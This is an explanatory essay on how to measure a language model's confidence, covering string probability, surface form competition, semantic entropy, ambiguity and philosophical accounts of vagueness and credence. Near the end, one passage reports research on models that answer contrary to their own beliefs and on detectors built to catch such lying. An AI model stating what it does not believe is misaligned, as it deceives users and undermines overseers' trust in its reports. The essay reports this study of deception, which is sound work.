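# What a language model's confidence is about: wording, meaning and vague answers

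## How a language model spreads probability over sentences

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chat assistants are language models with further training in answering questions. One obvious way to judge how confident an assistant is in an answer is to look at these probabilities. They belong to strings, which are exact sequences of words. A string differs from its content, which is what it says about the world (philosophers call this a proposition). Many strings can usually express the same content. So when a model gives an answer a low probability, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but divide the probability among several good ways of stating it. A measure of confidence that doesn't distinguish these cases will be too low when the model is uncertain only about the wording.

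### From tokens to strings

Models build text out of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the process as a loop in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. The model takes the prompt and the tokens produced so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

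The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

Suppose a model has to complete the line "Conditions this morning:" in a harbour weather log. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) If the model gives "thick" a probability of 0.2, then "fog" 0.5, then the end-of-text token 0.8, the string "thick fog" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08.

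A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise it. "There is thick fog over the harbour" will normally score far below "thick fog", though it tells the reader nothing more. Welch, Konuk and Smith note in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) that string probability falls exponentially with length. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. This helps with length, but probability is still divided among different ways of saying the same thing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", which are almost equal in length and describe the same event. A model gives each its own probability.

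Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible answers, but repeated sampling can estimate them. The program draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and repeats the whole run many times. If "fog" comes out in 50 of 100 runs, its probability is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. With ten runs, the number that Welch and colleagues use, the estimate is rougher, with a standard error of about 0.16. The result also depends on the temperature setting, which divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, which makes the spread look narrower than it is.

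Sampling whole responses matters more now that many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Welch and colleagues tested models that take images as well as text. In one of their examples, a model answers "3 inches" when the right answer is 2, and the probability of "3 inches" rises as the written reasoning converges on it. By the time the model answers, the preceding text has nearly determined the next tokens, so their high probability reflects agreement with the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. Agreement between separate runs, each with fresh reasoning, was still informative about whether the answer was correct.

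### Measuring the spread, and checking it

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of alternatives. For alternatives with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

in units called bits. Say the model completes the harbour log with "fog" half the time, "mist" a quarter of the time and "poor visibility" a quarter of the time. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Had "fog" taken all the probability, the entropy would be zero. An even three-way split would give the maximum, about 1.58.

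Entropy describes only the model's output, whereas calibration is the match between the model's stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Calibration is easy to check when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It is harder to check when the model can reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", because no single token's probability stands for the answer.

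A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), evaluates only how well uncertainty scores rank answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guesswork gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 70% of them, it has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. If it attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but its percentages are unreliable because every answer it gave 98% was wrong.

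In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a content, usually a number from 0 to 1. One content entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) connects credence and entailment by treating a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it holds. For the roll of a die, "the roll is odd" is the set of outcomes 1, 3 and 5. "The roll is 3" contains only one of those outcomes, so it entails "the roll is odd", and a coherent believer cannot have more credence in a 3 than in an odd roll.

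String probabilities don't follow this rule. A model asked about a die can easily give "3" a higher probability than "odd", because people seldom report a roll as "odd". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make a related point with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that imitates text will say "heads" as often as people write it in such a context, while one that aims to guess right should say it every time. A credence should instead match the coin's actual chance of landing heads, which neither frequency measures.

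### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem of many strings in their paper *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same concept in a given context, but all possible strings share a total probability of 1, so any probability given to one is unavailable to the other, even though either would do as an answer. This causes trouble in multiple-choice tests, where researchers commonly score a model by checking which listed option has the highest string probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, a model from 2020, ranked "USA" above "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer wording "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 ranked "Canada" higher.

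One way to correct for rare wording is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". A rare string scores low in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

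An accuracy figure cannot show how much competition there was in the first place. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore defined the amount directly. Let *L* be the list of options and, for each option *ℓ*, let *G*ₗ be the set of all strings that mean the same as *ℓ*, including *ℓ* itself. Then

$$\mathrm{SFC}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big).$$

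The competition is the probability of everything that expresses an option minus the probability of its one listed wording, summed over all the options. Nobody has a complete list of the members of *G*ₗ, so researchers cannot compute this sum directly. They can compute the total probability on the listed options, and the competition cannot exceed what remains. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it were on synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

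The same researchers then moved probability onto the listed options in six models, mainly by printing the options in the prompt, and measured accuracy. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, accuracy rose with the probability on the options in two models trained to follow instructions (rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98). It fell as that probability rose in two models trained only to predict text (−0.84 in both). A further experiment suggests that this is because the two measures depend on separate information: which strings are acceptable and which answer is right. Showing the models the options without the question raised the probability on those options from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding the question changed the probability by only about 3 points and accuracy by about 12.

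More recent models still have this problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares two English models, one trained on web text and the other on the same kind of text after machine translation into Spanish and back, which expressed the same knowledge in different words. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model got 72.3% right and the second 70.0%. When the researchers gave every option up to six wordings and scored it by the best one, the figures became 70.4% and 70.3%. They found similar effects in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. The gap between the first two models closed partly because the first model's accuracy fell. Some wrong options had been awkwardly phrased, and better phrasing made the model more likely to choose them. So correcting for wording makes the comparison fairer but, as in the 2023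 experiments, does not guarantee a higher score.

Scoring an answer by its most probable wording can also give a different result from adding up the probabilities of all its wordings. If a right answer has three wordings at 0.2 each and a wrong answer has one at 0.3, the wrong answer scores higher by the maximum, but the right answer scores higher by the sum, at 0.6. Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because they want to know whether the model has the fact in any form. The sum seems more natural as a measure of confidence, since it is the probability that the model will give that answer in any of its wordings.

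Adding up the probabilities of different wordings requires deciding which ones to include. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds up four forms of each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, which is uncontroversial. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are harder to group because most bathtubs have no whirlpool, although the literature on surface form competition uses them as its standard example of one concept in two wordings. Wagner and Abend ask how to group "probably heads", which differs in meaning from "heads" but certainly doesn't mean "tails".

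### Fog, mist and poor visibility

The harbour log raises the same difficulty, even though "fog" has an official definition. *Fog compared with Mist*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's cloud atlas, calls suspended droplets "fog" when they cut horizontal visibility to less than 1 km and "mist" when they do not. The entry adds that in practice mist counts as "light fog". The Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses the 1 km threshold for aviation, but its *Mist, fog, and haze* explains that "fog" in a public forecast generally means visibility below 180 metres, and that people often use the words interchangeably.

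"Fog" and "mist" are near-synonyms, words close in meaning that still differ in what they imply or stress. Adding their probabilities loses little if the log is for a walker. In a log for a pilot, however, only one of them can be right, because "fog" means visibility below 1 km and "mist" means visibility above it. Adding their probabilities would then hide a factual difference.

In everyday speech, "fog" and "mist" are also vague, which means there are borderline cases where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose the prompt gives the visibility as exactly 1,050 metres and asks for ordinary English, and the model splits evenly between "fog" and "mist". Measuring the visibility again wouldn't settle the choice. Now suppose the prompt asks for the WMO term but gives no visibility, and the model again splits evenly. This time the missing measurement would determine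 the answer. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Whether a borderline claim should get a middling credence at all is a question for theories of vagueness.

"Poor visibility" differs from "fog" in granularity, or how specific it is. In ordinary use, fog entails poor visibility, so both answers can be true, and a person should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. The model gave "fog" 0.5 and "poor visibility" 0.25, and the entropy formula treated them as mutually exclusive. Whether fog entails poor visibility also depends on the audience. In the Met Office's *Marine forecasts glossary*, "poor" means visibility between 1,000 metres and 2 nautical miles, and anything less is "very poor", so a sailor who hears "poor visibility" can rule out fog in the WMO's sense.

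*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Any such method has to decide which answers count as having the same meaning. For the three answers in the log, the entropy is 1.5 bits if they stay separate, 0.81 bits if "fog" and "mist" are grouped, and zero if all three are, even though the model and its probabilities are the same in each case.

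## Doubt about wording and doubt about content defined

Whether "fog" and "mist" should count as one answer or two depends partly on why the speaker alternates between them. To state this exactly, let *S* be the string a speaker produces and *W* the state of the world as the speaker takes it to be. In the harbour example, *W* is only the visibility in metres. It excludes facts about English, such as where the line between fog and mist falls, because including them would count doubt about words as doubt about the world.

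A speaker who doesn't know the visibility has credences in several values of *W*. Suppose she picks one value at random, in proportion to those credences, and describes it. People usually do something more sensible, such as saying they aren't sure. But a language model sampled many times would behave this way if its answers followed its credences, though whether it has credences is a separate question.

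Doubt about content is then the entropy of *W*, written *H*(*W*). Two standard identities connect it with the entropy of the strings:

$$H(S) = I(S;W) + H(S \mid W)$$

$$H(W) = I(S;W) + H(W \mid S)$$

*H*(*S* | *W*) is variation in wording. It is the entropy of the strings the speaker would use for a given state, averaged over all states and weighted by their probability. *H*(*W* | *S*) is the doubt that someone who knew the speaker's habits would still have, after hearing her answer, about which state she had picked. The shared term *I*(*S*;*W*), called mutual information, is the amount by which learning either the string or the state reduces the entropy of the other.

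So a speaker's answers vary either because she has different states in mind or because she words the same state differently. Her doubt about content either shows in her strings or stays hidden behind them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$H(S) - H(W) = H(S \mid W) - H(W \mid S).$$

String entropy overstates doubt about content by the variation in wording for the same content, and understates it by the doubt about content that remains once the string is known. The two errors may or may not cancel.

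*H*(*S* | *W*) measures variation, whatever its cause. One speaker may vary between "fog" and "mist" because she can't decide, and another because she knows both are fine. The two can have the same *H*(*S* | *W*), though only the first has any doubt about wording.

### Three observers

Ana has measured the visibility as exactly 1,000 metres. She writes in ordinary English and calls it "fog" half the time and "mist" the other half. Ben has no instrument. He thinks 300 metres and 3,000 metres are equally likely, and he would correctly call the first "fog" and the second "mist". Cleo has the same beliefs as Ben but always writes "poor visibility", which in ordinary use covers both distances.

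| Bits | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the strings, *H*(*S*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt about content, *H*(*W*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information, *I*(*S*;*W*) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variation in wording, *H*(*S* \| *W*) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubt hidden by the strings, *H*(*W* \| *S*) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben write the same words equally often, so any function of those frequencies gives the same number for both. But Ana has no doubt about the visibility, while Ben has 1 bit. Doubt about content therefore cannot be calculated from the string distribution alone. This is true even when the string entropy is zero, as it is for Cleo. A colleague who had measured 2,000 metres and always wrote "poor visibility" would produce the same log as Cleo but would know the visibility.

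Grouping the strings by meaning doesn't solve this problem. A program that merges "fog" and "mist" reports zero doubt for both Ana and Ben, which is wrong for Ben, while one that keeps them apart reports 1 bit for both, which is wrong for Ana. A better rule for judging sameness of meaning wouldn't help if it used only the question and the answers, because these are the same in both cases.

Most speakers are probably a mixture. For example, a speaker might think 300 and 1,000 metres equally likely, always say "fog" at 300, and split evenly between the two words at 1,000. She says "fog" three times in four, so her string entropy is 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 is variation in wording and 0.31 reflects the state. Her doubt about content is 1 bit. The string entropy is fairly close to that only because it includes the variation in wording and leaves out 0.69 bits of her doubt about content, and these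 two errors partly offset each other.

Cleo and her better-informed colleague have counterparts in everyday talk, where people say "around" both when they don't know the exact number and when they do. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) describes a teacher who says "around 30 students" while knowing that there are exactly 29, because nobody needs the exact figure. It also describes a party guest who hasn't counted the people there, is sure only that there were between 40 and 100, and says "around 70".

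### Asking again, or looking inside

One could also ask the observers how many metres they can see. Over many occasions, Ana would always answer 1,000, while Ben and Cleo would answer 300 about half the time and 3,000 the other half. In practice this is a good test, and it distinguishes Ana from Ben. It doesn't contradict the result above, because that result concerns the answers to a single question and the follow-up question adds evidence.

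The follow-up question distinguishes Ana's doubt from Ben's only if numbers leave less choice of wording than "fog" and "mist" do, and if the observers answer both questions from the same beliefs. Asking "Is it foggy?" would not help, because Ana and Ben would both say yes half the time. Ben's doubt also shows only across fresh conversations. If he has just written "fog" and gets the follow-up in the same conversation, he may say 300 metres to stay consistent, which looks like knowledge.

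A language model's internal activity might be even better evidence, since *W* is by definition the speaker's own view of the world. But a researcher would first have to establish which pattern of activity stands for a visibility of 300 metres and which for 3,000. Checking that requires cases in which the researcher already knows the model's estimate of the visibility, and the model's answers are an obvious place to look for them. So the reply is right that more evidence can distinguish the observers, but each method still needs some assumption about how that evidence relates to *W*.

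### The same distinction in the philosophy of language

Philosophers have considered these two doubts from the listener's side. Robert Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" describes a conversation as a process of elimination. The people talking share a context set, which is the set of possible worlds they treat as live options. According to Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, an assertion removes from this set every world incompatible with what the speaker said, unless somebody objects. But what the speaker said may itself depend on which world is actual.

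Yablo (2011), in *Assertion*, a lecture handout on the paper, quotes Stalnaker's example. A speaker tells O'Leary, "You are a fool." O'Leary is a fool but doesn't believe it. Daniels, who is standing nearby and is not a fool, thinks the speaker means him. Daniels knows that O'Leary is a fool, while O'Leary wrongly thinks that Daniels is one. In the table below, the row determines what the speaker said, and the column determines whether it is true.

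| What the remark says if the world is... | Truth in the actual world | Truth in the world as O'Leary sees it | Truth in the world as Daniels sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| as it actually is | true | false | true |
| as O'Leary sees it | true | false | true |
| as Daniels sees it | false | true | false |

O'Leary's row matches the actual one because he understood the remark, but his column differs because he has the facts wrong. Daniels has the facts right but misunderstood the remark, so his column matches and his row differs. Both think the speaker said something false, so if either replied only "that's not true", a listener couldn't tell which mistake he had made.

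In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker looks back on this framework and says that the facts determine both what a speaker says and whether it is true. His later example is a driver whose licence requires glasses. The driver tells a policeman, "I've got contacts," and the policeman, who takes "contacts" to mean acquaintances, answers that he doesn't care whom the driver knows.

Listeners who can't be sure which proposition a sentence expresses can still learn from it by keeping only the worlds in which the sentence, as people use it in that world, would be true. Stalnaker calls this the diagonal proposition, because it runs down the diagonal of a table like the one above. Suppose a listener doesn't know whether a forecaster uses "fog" for visibility below 180 metres or below 1,000, or whether the visibility is 100 metres or 500. If the forecaster says "fog", the listener can rule out only one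 of the four combinations, a visibility of 500 metres with a limit of 180.

Barker (2002), in *The Dynamics of Vagueness*, built a theory of vague adjectives on this idea. From his example, "Feynman is tall", a listener can learn about Feynman's height or about the standard for "tall". Suppose everyone knows that the standard is 180 centimetres, and Feynman's height may be 183, 181, 179 or 177. Accepting the sentence rules out the two lower heights. Now suppose everyone can see that Feynman is 181 centimetres tall, but a visitor wants to know what counts as tall locally, and the standard may be 184, 182, 180 or 178. Accepting the sentence rules out the two higher standards and adds nothing about Feynman's height. When all eight possibilities are open, four remain, and the listener has learned a little about both height and standard. Barker thinks this mixed case is normal.

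He also observes that measurements don't have this double effect. "Bill is six feet tall" gives Bill's height without showing what counts as tall. Similarly, the question about metres separated Ana from Ben because an answer in metres doesn't depend on what counts as "fog".

Lassiter (2009), in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, added probabilities. In his model a person spreads credence over possible worlds, and in each world people speak one perfectly precise language, so the person in effect assigns probabilities to pairs of a state of affairs and a language. The probability that a thing counts as tall is the sum of the probabilities of the languages in which "tall" applies to it. Lassiter illustrates a belief state with four worlds that have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose these are Ana's probabilities that the line between fog and mist is at 900, 950,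 1,050 and 1,100 metres. Her visibility of 1,000 metres counts as fog only if the line is at 1,050 or 1,100, so the probability that it does is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If Ben is certain that the line is at 1,000 metres, his probability for "fog" is also 0.5, but it comes entirely from his uncertainty about the visibility.

The model therefore separates the two doubts in the pairs but combines them in the overall probability that the word applies. It also doesn't specify how Ana would talk. If she thinks the probability that "fog" applies is 0.5, she need not write it half the time. She could always write it, or avoid the word.

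Not everyone accepts this distinction. Barker notes that Timothy Williamson rejects any systematic separation between knowledge of what a conversation is about and knowledge of the conversation itself. Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, so on his view the line between fog and mist is another fact Ana doesn't know. Other philosophers would call her undecided rather than ignorant. The formulas don't settle this dispute, since they require only that *W* leave out facts about language. Someone who follows Williamson can still use them, because Ana's ignorance of where the line falls is different from Ben's ignorance of the visibility.

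### Doubt about what the question asks

So far everyone has understood the question in the same way. Dev, a fourth observer, knows that the visibility was 300 metres at six o'clock and 3,000 metres at nine. Someone asks him what it was like "this morning", and he can't tell which time they mean. If he guesses, he will say "fog" half the time and "mist" the other half, just like Ana and Ben. He has no doubt about the weather, and once he knows the time he has no doubt about the word. Let *Q* be the speaker's reading of the question. Then

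$$H(S \mid W) = I(S;Q \mid W) + H(S \mid W, Q).$$

For a given state of the world, the strings can vary because the speaker reads the question in different ways, or because she words the answer to one reading in different ways. All of Dev's variation comes from the reading, and all of Ana's comes from the wording. *H*(*S* | *W*) includes both kinds of variation, so it measures variation in wording alone only when the reading is fixed.

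Baan and colleagues divide language production into steps that correspond roughly to these doubts. A speaker works out what the input means, decides what to convey, and puts it into words, and variation can enter at each step. At the first step, for example, a Greek sentence can omit its subject, so a translator can render the same verb as "she eats", "he eats" or "it eats". Variation at the second step includes more than doubt about content, though. People asked whether there should be guns at home will give different answers because their views differ, even if nobody is unsure of any fact.

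Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate doubt about what a question means, which they call denotational uncertainty, from doubt about the answer, which they call epistemic. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and possible readings *d*,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

The probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under each reading, weighted by how likely each reading is. An ambiguity is harmless if every reading leads to the same answer. If there had been fog at both six and nine, Dev could have answered without asking which time the questioner meant.

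Cole and colleagues ran their experiments on PaLM, a Google language model. For ambiguous questions, they prompted it to write out one interpretation before answering. They sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence by how often these matched the model's most likely answer. On questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous, this repetition measure ranked right and wrong answers about as well as string probability did, with an AUROC of 0.830 against 0.843. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that had not been filtered to remove ambiguous questions, repetition did slightly better, at 0.844 against 0.826. It was also much better calibrated there, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.052 against 0.205. Cole and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous questions may explain the difference, and they report larger gains from sampling on questions known to be ambiguous.

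Detecting ambiguity was much harder. Their best method classified 58% of questions correctly in a set where 53% were ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would have done almost as well. They suggest that nearly every question may be somewhat ambiguous, since people seldom underspecify on purpose. Another possible reason is that a model can use one reading without showing that it had others. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe this pattern in uses such as content moderation, where a model picks one meaning of a contested term like "hate speech". Their study is conceptual and doesn't measure the pattern. But if a model uses the same reading every time, repeated samples will show no spread across readings.

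This may help explain results that look contradictory. *MAQA* (2024) compares questions that each have several right answers with AmbigQA, a set of search questions that annotators have sorted into ambiguous and clear. Confidence measures lost much more AUROC on the questions with several right answers than on the ambiguous ones, apparently because most of the ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, reports that current measures perform close to random under ambiguity. It uses two question sets for which the true probability of each answer is available, and even a perfectly informed model should spread its answers on them. High entropy can then mean that the model's probabilities match the true ones, so it no longer signals a likely mistake. The two papers test different things, so a drop in performance on "ambiguous data" is hard to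 interpret without knowing whether the questions have several readings or one reading with several good answers.

### Splitting the uncertainty three ways

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, offer the most explicit attempt to measure doubt about the question separately. Their example is "Who won the race?", asked without saying which race. Let *x* be the question as written, *Z* the question the user had in mind, and *Y* the correct answer. Let *p* be the true distribution of answers given *x*, and *q* the model's. If the penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, the expected penalty has three parts:

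$$\underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid x)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid Z, x)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The specification term is the expected improvement from learning what the user meant. The residual term is the randomness that remains in the answer after the user's meaning is known. The epistemic term is the extra penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The three terms correspond, in that order, to asking the user, declining to answer, and improving the model.

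In this scheme, Dev's 1 bit is all specification uncertainty. If the visibility is in fact 300 metres, the true distribution puts all its probability on "fog" but Ben gives it only 0.5, so his 1 bit is all epistemic. Ana's case fits less well. If *Y* is a string, and ordinary speakers use either word half the time at 1,000 metres, her 1 bit is residual, and the recommended action is to decline to answer a question whose answer she knows. The experiments avoid this by grouping answers by meaning before computing any of the terms, so the method relies on that earlier step to deal with wording.

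To estimate the terms, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, write five possible clarifications of each question. They then compared the answers of several models, or several trained versions of one model, across the clarifications. The AUROC figures below are for versions of Gemma E4B, a small open model from Google, on AmbigQA. They measure how well each score identifies ambiguous questions and, separately, wrong answers to clear questions.

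| Score | Ambiguous questions | Wrong answers to clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Residual | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Epistemic | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Undivided entropy, no clarifications | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The specification term was moderately good at finding ambiguous questions, while undivided entropy was no better than chance. For finding wrong answers, undivided entropy was better than any part of the split. So the evidence supports separating out this doubt to decide when to ask the user, but not to catch mistakes. The pattern was less clear with a group of four different models, where the specification term reached only 0.60 on ambiguous questions and was marginally better than the residual term at finding errors (0.723 against 0.720).

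A second test gave higher figures for the specification term but is weaker evidence about ambiguity. The researchers deleted key information from a passage and tried to detect the deletion from the models' answers to a question about the passage. With Gemma E4B, the specification term reached 0.77, but undivided entropy was almost as good at 0.76. Also, the question was as clear as before, but the passage no longer contained a fact needed to answer it. By the definitions used here, that is doubt about content, although Vashurin and colleagues count it as underspecified input.

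They also prove a counterpart of the result about Ana and Ben. The same distribution of answers can arise because the question is clear and the outcome is random, or because the outcome is fixed and only the user's meaning is unknown. Dividing the uncertainty between the specification and residual terms therefore requires more than questions and answers. It also requires outside information about what users mean, or an assumption about it. In these experiments that information came from GPT-5.6 Luna's clarifications, so the 0.67 depends partly on how well that model guesses what people meant to ask.

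## Which quantity counts as confidence in a claim

The formulas above start from a speaker's credences. A language model doesn't come with credences, so anyone who applies the formulas to a model has to pick a number it produces and treat that number as the model's degree of belief. There are at least four candidates, and the table gives invented values of each for the claim that visibility in the harbour is below 1 km.

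| Quantity | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | Multiply the token probabilities of "Visibility in the harbour is below 1 km" | 0.0002 |
| Assent | Ask whether the claim is true, and compare the total probability of all ways of saying yes with that of all ways of saying no | 0.80 |
| P(True) | Present the claim as a proposed answer and read off the probability of the label "true" | 0.95 |
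| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage, or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | "90%" |

Assent and P(True) both use the probability of a verdict on the claim. P(True) uses two fixed labels and usually concerns an answer the model has just given, whereas assent counts natural replies and covers any claim.

The sentence probability is not a credence. "Visibility in the harbour is below 900 km" is always true, and a model that has learned anything about weather should be almost certain of it. But hardly anybody would write that sentence, so its probability is close to zero. Correcting for length wouldn't fix this, since the sentence is improbable mainly because it is pointless. The probability of its negation is also close to zero, whereas coherent credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

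### Adding up the ways of saying yes

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build a credence from the replies to "Is it the case that *p*?" Their first attempt is the probability of "yes". This is too low, because the model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all assenting replies, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". If *q*ₚ is the question and *A* is the set of these replies, the total is

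$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid q_p).$$

This is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore define *ds*(*p*) in the same way for dissenting replies and take the ratio

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a claim is true, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "indeed" 0.1, "no" 0.15 and a refusal to answer 0.25. Its confidence in the claim is 0.5 if we count only "yes", and 0.6 if we count both assenting replies. If we divide the probability of assent by the probability of assent or dissent, it is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Nobody has a full list of assenting replies, so in practice Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

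The ratio accounts for different wordings of the answer, but the question still contains the words of the claim. So the ratio doesn't separate Ana from Ben, who could both end up with 0.5 for "Is it foggy?" Rewording the question can also change the probability even when the meaning stays the same. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although a credence in one proposition should be one number. Averaging over many phrasings might help, but they think it would need its own justification.

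They also reject the ratio because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which, unlike "triangle", express attitudes to the claim. If a model gives "probably" 0.97, "yes" 0.02 and "no" 0.01, the ratio of "yes" to "yes" plus "no" is 0.67, but it is based on only 3% of the probability. Including the hedges is difficult too, because "probably" has a probability of its own and also expresses a degree of belief, and there is no obvious way to combine the two scales.

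Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges on purpose. A speaker should say "I'm certain" only if her credence is high, and we can check whether she follows this rule only if her credence is defined independently of her hedges. That seems a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but it doesn't make the remaining 3% representative. A cautious model will hedge most on the claims for which its credence matters.

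A further limit is that the ratio measures only what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes. Such answers are hard to detect. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed in their written reasoning. The three detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The fourth, which used the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the test favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

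The definition doesn't require the credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a norm that a model can violate, and defend it with a 1998 argument by James Joyce. Each credence gets a score equal to its squared distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The two scores are added, and a lower total is better. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p* scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true. With 0.5 in each she would score 0.50, so her incoherent credences, which add up to 1.2, do worse in either case.

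The evidence on whether models meet this norm is mixed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models reported credences that violated basic axioms of probability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models' answers to questions about their beliefs passed consistency checks more often.

### Doubts about whether there is anything to measure

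Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models literally mean that models have a mental state of the kind people have. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Some of it comes from probes, small separate networks that take a model's internal activity as input and can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. But that activity could represent something other than belief, or belief that doesn't come in degrees.

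Even if language models have credences, the usual techniques might miss them. A stated confidence is only one of many the model could have produced. The frequency of an answer over many runs depends on the temperature and sampling method the user chooses. Keeling and Street accept that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 removes this distortion, but they still object that nobody has explained why answer frequencies should match credences.

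Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt current ways of measuring belief in language models more than they doubt that models can have beliefs. They had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences with "not", so the probes had not been detecting belief in the content. They propose that, to count as belief-like, an internal state should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logical combinations and rewordings, and the same across topics, and that the model should use it to produce its output.

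They also reject the objection that a model merely predicts text, because what a system is for doesn't determine how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

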